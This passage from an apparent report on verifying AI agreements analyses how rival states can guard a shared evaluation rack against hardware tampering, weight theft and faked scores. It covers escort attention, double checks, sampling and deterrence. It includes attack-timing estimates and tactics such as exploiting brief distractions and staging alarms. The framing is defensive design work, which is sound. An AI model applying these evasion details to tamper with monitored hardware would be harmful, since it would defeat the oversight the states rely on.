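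Experts are vulnerable too. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for small growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. In another experiment, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung growths failed to report a large mass in the breast. Experience sometimes helps. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla more often than novices did, although, according to the paper's subtitle, expertise can also increase inattentional blindness.

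A police experiment is closer to an escort's work. During a simulated traffic stop, 58 per cent of trainees and 33 per cent of experienced officers failed to notice a gun in plain view on the dashboard, although both groups had learned to look for danger.

Unlike these observers, an escort knows that an attack is possible and roughly what it would look like, which should help a great deal. In routine readings of brain scans from 60 patients, neuroradiologists missed known lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists who had been told to look for that type of lesion missed only four or five on average. But an attacker will choose a device that is not on the escort's list, make it look ordinary, and pick the moment to use it. The gorilla experiments did not test this kind of deliberate evasion. Hults and colleagues also caution that many of the medical studies do not separate inattentional blindness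 from other reasons for missing things. This matters little in practice for an escort, because a missed interposer is in the server whatever the reason it was missed.

The most useful result for writing the escorts' instructions comes from a study in which surgeons and trainees watched a film of an operation where somebody had left a swab at the edge of the picture. Of those who only watched, 47 per cent noticed the swab, compared with 8 per cent of those who also had to count the movements of two instruments. Almost everyone in both groups saw a stray suture in the centre. An escort who ticks boxes, counts screws or writes down times while the server is open is therefore likely to miss something beside the slot where the technician is working. The duty engineers in the control room can keep the record instead, and the escorts can count the tools after the technician has stepped back.

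Better recruitment probably won't solve the problem, because a review of 38 articles found little sign that standard tests of mental ability predict who will notice an unexpected object. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with a different task and different expectations. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports newer evidence that people have some awareness of objects they do not knowingly see, but a faint impression is unlikely to make an escort stop a repair.

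### Long watches

Attention also fades with time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for rare, brief signals, such as a double step by the hand of a clock-like device. They detected clearly fewer signals after the first half hour. Other work suggests that the decline starts earlier. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research that followed Mackworth's experiments in *The vigilance decrement*.

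Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes also markedly reduced the decline.

Psychologists disagree about what changes in the observer. Some experiments suggest that people become worse at telling a signal from background activity, and others that they stop attending for a while. The best-supported explanation is that they become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which found that observers begin by expecting too many signals and then adjust their reports to match the actual number. At the rack, that number may be zero for years. An escort who makes the same adjustment will gradually stop calling halts, even though their eyesight and training are as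 good as ever.

The two states can counteract this by making it easy for escorts to interrupt the work. Both sides should accept "I could not see the left hand" as a sufficient written reason for a stop, and supervisors should worry about an escort who never stops the work.

Escorting a repair is only loosely similar to Mackworth's task, because the technician talks and moves, and the escort may have only 20 minutes of work in a day. A guard beside a closed cabinet, or an operator watching a camera picture of an empty room, is in almost exactly the same position as Mackworth's volunteers, except that the shift may last eight hours. The states should assume that nobody will reliably notice a brief event on such a screen, and should use motion and door sensors to alert the operator to check the picture.

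### Second checks that copy the first

Hospitals have publicly tested the two-person principle more often than any armed force has. For risky drugs, many require a second nurse to check the patient, the medicine and the dose. The second nurse is supposed to work out the answer independently, without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse supplies information that may influence the second, for instance by saying "that's five milligrams, isn't it?"

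Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these. Of those, 36 doses (1 per cent) got an independent check, 92.5 per cent got a primed check, and the rest got an incomplete check or none. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been checked then looked for errors. Where policy required a double check, errors were about as common with one as without. The estimated odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher.

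Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these doses, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps nurses who choose to ask for a check want to know whether the dose is right, rather than just to get a required signature. They may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't separate the two explanations. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well such checks work.

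*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, and another measured only how often nurses made the checks. The third, a simulation in which researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses, found no significant effect. Only a third of the nurses who had to double-check caught a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent of those who did not. All of the double-checkers caught a wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent of the others. The two groups handled different drugs, so the comparison is rough, but a second person seems to help more with catching a wrong drug than a wrong dose.

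*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows how double checks fail under pressure. Teams made 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the faulty step but missed the mistake, and in the other 15 they apparently never checked that step.

Nurses give reasons for skipping checks that also apply in server rooms. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, crowded rooms, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague. Junior nurses also hesitate to challenge senior ones. In one children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of 15 steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but they most often skipped the hardest step, independently checking the dose calculation, which they did in only 30 per cent of cases. Escorts at the rack will probably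 compare every serial number but skimp on comparing the circuit board with its photographs.

Nurses double-check more when they have less confidence in their colleagues. Escorts from rival states have an advantage here because they start with very little confidence in each other, though this may change as they get to know each other. But they have to look for tampering that someone has tried to hide, not just the honest mistakes that nurses check for.

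A procedure can easily prime the escorts by accident. In the memory replacement described earlier, the technician announces each movement, which gives the escorts time to object but also tells them what they are about to see. They need some checks that the technician cannot influence. Each escort, without having seen the approved list, could read the new module's serial number aloud to their own duty engineer, who has the list. Before the lid goes back on, the escorts could also separately mark on a blank plan of the server every part that looks different from the last inspection, before comparing notes.

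### Minot and Y-12

In late August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew believed that all the missiles were unarmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* explains that four groups were supposed to check the missiles before take-off, but a Defense Science Board study found that they had not followed the procedures. An officer in the bomber's crew made the last check but inspected only one of the two pylons that held the missiles, the one with the harmless load. At Barksdale, the weapons sat on the ramp for nine hours before a crew from the base came to unload them, followed the procedure and discovered that they were nuclear.

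The observers at Minot were present but did not look, and for nine hours at Barksdale no observer knew there was anything to guard. The four checks at Minot can hardly have been independent, since the groups worked in the same organisation and each may have relied on the others. The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) concluded that the service's focus on the nuclear mission had diminished since 1991 and that declining experience had led to "waning expertise".

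This is the nuclear case that most resembles work at the rack, because it involved routine handling of equipment by people who expected no trouble. The officer's half-inspection was dangerous because a glance at a correct missile felt like confirmation that the rest were correct too. An escort who finds everything in order at the front of a server may likewise assume that the back is fine.

On 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. Security Magazine reports that they cut through the perimeter fences, reached the building that holds the nation's bomb-grade uranium, and defaced it with spray paint and blood. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), found "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms". It also criticised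 the site for failing to maintain critical security equipment and relying too much on compensatory measures, which are stopgaps used when equipment is out of order.

The guards received the alarms but discounted them as evidence of an intrusion. The broken equipment was a separate problem because it left some places unmonitored.

The lesson about alarms from Y-12 also applies to the rack, although Y-12 is a large industrial site whose guards faced strangers at a fence rather than a colleague tampering with hardware. If the room's sensors give one false alarm a week and a real intrusion happens once in ten years, the operators will deal with about 520 false alarms for each real one. An operator who assumes every alarm is false will be right 99.8 per cent of the time. Training alone can't solve this problem. The two states also need sensors that rarely give false alarms, a fixed response that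 nobody at the desk may waive, and a rule that the rack holds no secrets while a sensor is out of order.

### Comparing the gap with the attack

Since escorts will sometimes be away or look away, designers need to know how long a gap the hardware can tolerate. Let *U* be the longest credible unobserved interval, *A* the shortest credible time for an attack, and *m* a safety margin. The arrangement is sound if

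*m* × *U* < *A*

*A* should include only the work that an attacker has to do unobserved. If a legitimate repair already requires the technician to open, close and restart the server, these steps don't count toward *A*.

Published times, such as the three minutes Schneier quotes for TEE.fail, are little help here because an attacker who leaves a device in place does not have to wait while it works. The times in the table below are therefore assumptions, chosen to show the method. The two states should replace them with measurements their own engineers make on an identical rack.

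| Step | Interposer, locked and running server | Device on a service port, locked and running server | Interposer, server open for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet's locks and seals | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | Already done |
| Cut the power and open the server | 60 seconds | Not needed | Already done |
| Fit the device | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Close the server | 60 seconds | Not needed | Part of the repair |
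| Close the cabinet and restore the seals | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | Part of the repair |
| **Time at the rack** | **300 seconds** | **160 seconds** | **30 seconds** |
| Restart | 300 seconds, after the attacker has finished with the server | Not needed | Part of the repair |

In the first case, the server is locked and running, and the owner state's escort breaks the rules by leaving for two minutes while the testing state's escort stays alone with the closed cabinet. *U* is 120 seconds. Fitting an interposer takes 300 seconds, but the rule concerns the shortest attack, and attaching a device to a service port takes only 160. That is still longer than *U*, but agents who had practised on the same cabinet might need half that time, and 80 seconds is well within *U*.

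A gap of 30 seconds would be much safer, because even the service-port attack takes more than five times as long. The interposer is also harder to hide, because the server has to stop while it is installed. On these assumptions, the server would be down for seven and a half minutes, from the power failure to the end of the restart, and both control rooms would see the test end. The device on the service port might cause no interruption, which is a good reason to lock the ports as well as the cabinet.

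When a server is already open for repair, a dropped tray of screws might make the owner state's escort look away for ten seconds. An attack that takes 30 seconds would not fit in that gap, but with practice the attacker might need only 15 and might be able to spread the work over several gaps, making a normal-looking movement after each. Designers should therefore compare the time an attack needs with the total unobserved time in a visit, not the longest single gap.

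A second loyal escort reduces that total sharply if the two are distracted at different times. Suppose that the server is open for 20 minutes and that each escort looks elsewhere for 5 per cent of the time. One escort alone would leave 60 seconds uncovered. With two, the time when both are looking elsewhere averages

0.05 × 0.05 × 1,200 seconds = 3 seconds

A falling tray spoils this calculation because it makes both of them turn round together.

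Even a three-second gap in observation may be too long, because a technician holding the approved module could perhaps swap it for a doctored one in two seconds. Nobody can promise to watch a technician's hands for 20 minutes without missing two seconds. So when a server is open, the states can't rely on keeping gaps shorter than an attack takes. They need a way to detect an attack before it does harm.

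### Why a moment matters more at a server

The U.S. Air Force's allowance for momentary breaches works when the quickest harmful act takes much longer than a moment and technicians can verify the component again afterwards. A closed and locked rack comes fairly close to meeting the first condition. The two states could agree to record a lapse of up to 30 seconds beside such a rack without counting it as a violation.

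The rules should not allow even a brief lapse in observation beside an open server, since two seconds may be enough to tamper with it. If either escort loses sight of the technician's hands, work should stop while both escorts inspect the server again from the beginning. These stoppages will happen often, so the rules should treat them as a normal part of the job.

The rack holds no secrets during a repair, so the states have hours or days to inspect it for hidden devices before the next test.

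### Slower attacks and shorter gaps

Locks on individual servers slow attacks, because a technician who opens the cabinet to replace one server would need another key to open its neighbours. The locks don't protect the server under repair, but a rigid cover inside it could leave only the faulty module's slot exposed. The escorts would have a smaller area to watch, and an attacker could no longer work at the edges of the scene, where the surgeons missed the swab. The cover may interfere with cooling, so it would have to come off in front of the escorts before the server restarts.

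A switch under each server's lid can report an opening to both control rooms, even when an escort is absent, though it does not slow the attacker down. The switch has to work when the server has no power, since an attacker may unplug the server first. Each state will want its own switch on its own circuit, because the host could disable a single shared switch. If a lid opens without an approved request, the states should take the server out of use until they have inspected it, however plausible the explanation.

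Two cameras, one from each state and at different angles, cover moments when both escorts look away. The recordings are most useful because someone who wasn't there can replay them and slow them down. Before releasing its share of the key for the next test, each state could have an engineer review the repair from both angles. This engineer has not heard the technician's announcements and only has to look for anything odd, a role close to that of the extra reviewer Hults and colleagues recommend. For a 20-minute repair, the two recordings take 40 minutes to watch at normal speed, and the reviewer can pause whenever their attention flags.

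Either camera could record a written key or test questions on a screen, so all screens should face away from the cameras. A person's body or a raised lid can block both views at once. If neither recording shows the technician's hands throughout, the states should open the server again and inspect it before the next test.

Short shifts keep the escorts alert. Since half of the usual decline in alertness comes in the first 15 minutes, a pause at that point seems sensible. The technician would step back, the escorts would cover the server, and everyone would rest for a few minutes. Handovers to a new team are riskier, because the people leaving are thinking about something else and those arriving don't know what the server looked like at the start. Handovers should happen only with the server covered and both teams in the room.

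Stopping work at every interruption counters deliberate distraction. If a telephone rings, someone faints or a tray falls, the technician takes their hands out of the server before anyone turns to look. The escorts can practise this order until it is automatic. In a medical emergency or a fire, they leave at once, and the server counts as exposed.

A host could exploit the rule by arranging a disturbance whenever it wanted to delay a test. Each disturbance would require the visiting state to carry out an inspection and might take up an hour. The record should therefore include the cause of every interruption and whether a server was open at the time. Three false fire alarms in a year may be bad luck, but the visiting state should be suspicious if all three happened while a server was open.

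Replacing whole servers as sealed units moves most of these problems to the joint workshop. But the cabinet must still be open during the exchange, and someone can reach a service port on a neighbouring server in a second or two. Locked covers for those ports are cheap, and the escorts can check them before the cabinet closes.

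## Testing the arrangement and acting on a violation

The two states need to test the agreed zones, locks, escorts and stop commands before the first real weights arrive. They also need to settle in advance what happens when something goes wrong, which proposals for AI agreements often neglect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, ends its analysis once a violation is detected. It leaves open what response should follow and what would make that response a deterrent.

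### Rehearsals on a dummy rack

The safest place to practise is a dummy rack, with the same cabinet and servers as the real one but a public model and throwaway questions. Its parts should never move to the real rack, because too many people will have handled them.

The teams can start with ordinary repairs and then rehearse awkward cases, such as a missing escort, a fire alarm while a server is open, or a seal whose number isn't on any list. Officials in both capitals should take part, because they will make some of the decisions. British hosts and Norwegian inspectors disagreed about what a 75-minute limit covered, but fortunately they discovered this in an exercise.

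The dummy rack should also run for several weeks with nobody attacking it. Cankaya argues that any such system needs testing to identify its typical false alarms and their sources. If a certain memory error sets off an alarm twice a month on an untouched rack, the same alarm at the same rate on the real one probably doesn't indicate an attack. Without that baseline, each state would have to guess the cause, and would probably guess in its own favour.

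### Agreed attempts to break the rules

Ordinary rehearsals show whether people can follow the procedure, but testing whether it stops an attacker requires red-teaming, in which people play the attackers. The red team might plant harmless dummy devices, stage distractions or bring a spare part with a forged label. The escorts would know that such attempts happen, but not when.

Escorts who catch 20 staged attacks in a row may still miss a substantial share of attacks. If they miss a share *m*, their chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − *m*)^20, which is still 5 per cent when *m* is 14 per cent. The states can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the escorts miss fewer than about one attack in seven. To lower that limit to one in 20, the escorts would need to catch 59 in a row.

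Even then, the figure applies only to attacks like the staged ones. Cankaya points out that a state can test attacks in secret on a replica and use only those that prove reliable, so real attacks will be better than average. Each state also has a reason to hold back in a joint exercise. The owner state is willing to demonstrate ways to steal weights, because it fears that theft, but it may not reveal a good way to fake a score. Cankaya favours open red-teaming, so that an attacker would need to find a weakness that outsiders had missed. A cash prize might attract people with no stake in either state.

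Exercises at the real rack are riskier, because a person caught fitting a genuine device could claim it was a drill. Before each exercise, the planners should give a neutral party a sealed envelope containing the plan and the dummy device's serial number. Without an envelope, no incident should be accepted as a drill. The U.S. Air Force makes its training seals easy to tell from real ones, but an obviously fake interposer would make the test too easy, so the dummy has to be identified by its recorded serial number instead. The rack should hold no secrets during an exercise, and both states should inspect it afterwards.

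### Surprise checks and random teardowns

Surprise checks show how people behave on ordinary days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as possible now. It also cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level adds destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. They do not consider that level feasible yet. However, a single guarded rack should be easier to audit than a whole company.

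A host that controls visas and the front gate usually knows in advance when an inspector will arrive. Escorts who already live near the site can instead ask for a check at an hour's notice. They might examine the seals, count the spares in the storeroom or replay last week's recordings. An inspector who opens a server could also plant something, so an opposing pair has to watch inspectors as closely as technicians.

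Neither state should control which server the inspectors open. Each can write down a number in secret, then both reveal their numbers and add them. If a rack has 18 servers and the states choose 11 and 14, the sum is 25, and subtracting 18 gives server 7. The result is random as long as one state chose its number at random, so neither has to trust the other.

MIRI suggests inspecting most of the equipment from the outside, opening some of it, and destroying a few parts to examine them in a laboratory. Laboratory analysts have almost unlimited time, and an attacker cannot know what they might notice. But MIRI estimates that taking apart ten racks this way would cost tens of millions of dollars each time.

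If a share *p* of the parts are altered and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one follows the same formula as for the spare modules:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 5 per cent, this gives:

- 20 checks: 1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent
- 59 checks: 1 − 0.95^59 = 95 per cent

When the total number of modules is large, it hardly affects how many need checking. The same 59 checks work for ten thousand modules or a million, which makes sampling attractive in big data centres, where a cheater may need to alter many machines.

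Nuclear inspectors learn to distinguish the chance of selecting an altered item from the chance of identifying it, according to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*. If inspectors recognise only half the altered modules they examine, 59 checks have a 78 per cent chance of finding one, instead of 95 per cent.

One altered module in the shared rack may be enough to steal a key. If the rack and its spares contain 200 modules and one is altered, a random sample of *n* modules has an *n*/200 chance of including it, so checking 59 finds it about 30 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance requires 190 checks, and if those checks destroy the modules, only ten remain to run the rack. The states do better to inspect every module without damaging it and to use destructive tests only on a small sample.

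Opening servers repeatedly helps to catch a device that has to stay in place. If inspectors open one of the 18 servers at random each month, they have a 50 per cent chance of finding a device hidden in one of them for a year, again assuming that they recognise it. If the attacker needs the device for only one month, the chance is 6 per cent.

### The adversary who fears discovery

Since the two states cannot check everything, they also need to make cheating unattractive. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, developed a theory of how to do this. Cryptographers had mostly designed for either an opponent who follows the rules while trying to learn secrets or one who will do anything. Designing for the first gave weak protection, while the protection needed against the second was slow and computationally demanding. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary will break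 any rule, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. They thought this described many business, political and diplomatic relationships.

Aumann and Lindell measure protection by a deterrence factor between 0 and 1, the minimum chance that the honest side notices an attempt to cheat. With a factor of 0.5, that side notices at least half of all attempts. They stress that the other attempts may succeed.

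Cankaya applies the idea to rival states. Someone openly attacking a fortress can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, but a state that must stay hidden loses the first time anyone notices. Its rival can therefore keep adding imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. If each forged test has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, a state that forges ten has an 89 per cent chance of being caught.

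This works only while the state cares about staying hidden. In a crisis, a host might seize the rack openly. Exposure must also harm the cheater, and it may not if only the victim knows about it. Asharov and Orlandi observe in *Calling out Cheaters* that a powerful cheater has little to fear from a victim who cannot prove anything to a third party. Their protocol gives the victim evidence that outsiders can check, that nobody can forge against an innocent party, and that does not reveal the victim's secrets.

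The shared rack can meet these conditions only in part. If both control rooms sign a hash of each camera recording every hour, an outsider can confirm that nobody edited the recordings later. But a recording may not show who damaged a seal. The testing state would also struggle to prove a leak of its questions without showing them to somebody. The owner state might have to reveal a spy to prove that its rival was running the owner's model.

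### Why the thief's gain matters

Asharov and Orlandi compare what a cheater can expect with what it would get by being honest. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *C* the cost of exposure and *d* the chance of detection. If exposure wipes out the gain, as it largely does for a forged result, honesty pays when

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

A thief keeps the copied weights even after exposure, so honesty then pays only when

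*d* > *G* / *C*

which is Cankaya's condition rearranged. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 20, the checks must catch a forger at least 33 per cent of the time but a thief at least 50 per cent. With a gain of 30 and the same cost, the figure for the forger rises to 60 per cent and the figure for the thief to 150 per cent. Even certain exposure would not deter the thief.

Aumann and Lindell noted that detection deters less if the cheater keeps what they gained, just as a bank robber has less to fear if caught robbers may keep the money. In the strongest of their three definitions, a cheater who is detected learns nothing. The physical equivalent is to detect the attack before any secret leaves the room, for example by inspecting an empty server before the model weights arrive or by searching people at the exit.

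Neither Cankaya nor MIRI claims that deterrence is enough to protect secrets. Cankaya accepts that a leak of a few bits could matter in a room where a rival's machines process model weights, and MIRI contrasts its own problem with guarding a secret, where one mistake can mean failure. The testing state can reasonably rely on deterrence to keep results trustworthy, but the owner state should treat it as a supplement to measures that stop theft. Test questions fall between these two cases because stolen ones lose most of their value once the testing state knows it must replace them.

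### What to do after a violation

Under the nuclear definition, an opportunity to tamper is already a violation, so most violations at the rack will involve no theft. The response has to be strict enough for a real attack and routine enough to use after a harmless lapse. The table compares a possible procedure with the U.S. Air Force's rules, mainly those for a broken seal.

| Step | At the shared rack | U.S. Air Force |
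|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any escort or duty engineer ends the test, and the software erases the secrets | Team members stop an unauthorised act immediately |
| Keep control | An opposing pair stays with the unplugged rack until both states have sealed it | The unit keeps control of the system until it has resolved the matter |
| Preserve evidence | Both states copy the recordings and logs and photograph the seals | The unit investigates with the weapons safety manager |
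| Revoke | Each state withdraws its certificate for the machine and replaces any exposed keys | Improper storage can cost a critical component its certification |
| Inspect or replace | The joint workshop examines the server, and the states discard it if doubt remains | The unit checks the system's integrity |
| Decide on results | Both states apply rules agreed before the test | No equivalent |
| Resume | Both states sign, fit new seals and issue new certificates | The unit reseals the system once it is sure of its integrity |

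The sequences are similar, but in the U.S. Air Force a maintenance commander decides what to do. In 2013 the Air Force also required a planned response to seals accidentally broken during authorised work. Two rival states need such a plan even more, because no commander can decide for both of them when a seal breaks.

Erasing the memory protects the weights but may destroy evidence of what was running. The states should erase it anyway, because a leak of the weights would be permanent, and they should keep their logs and recordings on separate devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, similarly requires AI hardware in general to be switched off when monitoring cannot give enough assurance, with inspectors or other approved methods continually confirming that it stays off.

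The states can revoke a machine's certificate on suspicion, because a new one is easy to issue. Revocation prevents the machine from receiving more secrets. Sakurai notes that a chip manufacturer may take time to act on a report of a compromised machine, so an organisation that issued its own certificate can withdraw it faster. Recordings are worth keeping for years because, as Cankaya suggests, they can be re-examined with newer software. A cheat would then have to evade detection methods that do not yet exist.

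Other barriers can sometimes show that a lapse did no harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a US missile crew who fell asleep when they should have been watching a container of missile codes. Investigators found that the codes had stayed in locked containers whose combinations only the crew knew, that guards had controlled access to the site, and that the codes were already out of date. At the rack, intact locks, lid switches and two sets of recordings could be similarly reassuring if an escort dozed off beside a closed cabinet, but less convincing if a server had been open.

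### Whether the results stand

Inspectors who find an interposer may not be able to tell when it was fitted. The states should therefore treat all results since their last jointly signed inspection as provisional. If they inspect monthly, a violation puts at most about a month of tests in doubt.

An interposer might let someone copy the weights, which does not change a score, or swap the model, which does. Repeating the test on another server is better than arguing about what the device did. For this, the testing state needs a reserve of unused questions of similar difficulty. The two scores will rarely match exactly. On 100 questions, chance alone can easily move a score of 40 by five points, so a second score of 43 would support the first, while a score of 70 would need an explanation.

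### False alarms and blame

A failed check does not show what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off every discovery as a malfunction, but that a state that treats ambiguous signs as proof may repeat the mistake of the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing the problem to error or malice, but leaves the design open.

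The IAEA has terms for the early stages that let inspectors record a problem without deciding who is guilty or making an accusation. A "safeguards implementation issue" is anything that needs clarification or follow-up. A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency, for instance between a plant's records and what inspectors saw. An "anomaly" is more serious. It is an unusual condition that might result from diverting nuclear material or that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion. A refusal of access or evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment can count as an anomaly.

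The IAEA usually reports to a state within 60 days of an inspection, but a test that is holding up a model's release needs an answer within days.

A series of different checks can turn a weak suspicion into a strong one. Suppose the rack's seals cause five false alarms a year, and a real break-in disturbs a seal once every five years. Only one suspicious seal in 26, or 4 per cent, then points to an attack. Engineers next compare the inside of the server with photographs. If they find something wrong after 90 per cent of real break-ins but only 1 per cent of innocent alarms, the chance of an attack when both checks look bad is

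(1 × 0.9) ÷ (1 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.01) = 78 per cent

That justifies replacing the server, but not a public accusation. The figure is also too high if one innocent cause can affect both checks. For example, a clumsy technician might damage the seal and leave a cable in the wrong place.

Cankaya warns that a device can also leak information through faults, with one bit conveyed by whether it fails in each test. He proposes that the two sides investigate if faults exceed a set limit. Without a limit, 100 tests could leak 100 bits. If the states allow at most three unexplained faults in 100 tests, the pattern of failures can carry only about 17 bits, far short of a 256-bit key.

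### A staged violation

A state gains little by breaking its own seal to escape a bad result if every violation leads to a repeat test within a fixed time, rather than just cancelling the result. The two states can also keep each score encrypted until both have signed the record of the session, so that neither can claim a procedural fault after seeing a score it dislikes. This helps less against the state that owns the model, which can probably predict the score.

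Asharov and Orlandi deal with a similar trick, in which a cheater quits as soon as it sees that the next check will expose it. Their protocol makes each party commit before it learns which check it faces. A host might try the same trick by announcing a gas leak just after the draw selects server 7. The agreement should count any refusal after the draw as a failed inspection, and an opposing pair should guard the server until the inspection can take place.

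Repeated disruptions with no clear culprit are harder to handle than a withheld key share, because the states don't know whom to penalise. If interrupted tests counted as failures, the testing state could block a model by breaking seals, and if they counted as passes, the owner state could break seals to get its model approved. After two or three unexplained interruptions, the states should probably leave the model's status unchanged and repeat the test in a third country with new hardware and different escorts. Repeating the test still rewards the side that wanted a delay, so the agreement should fix the date of the new test in advance.
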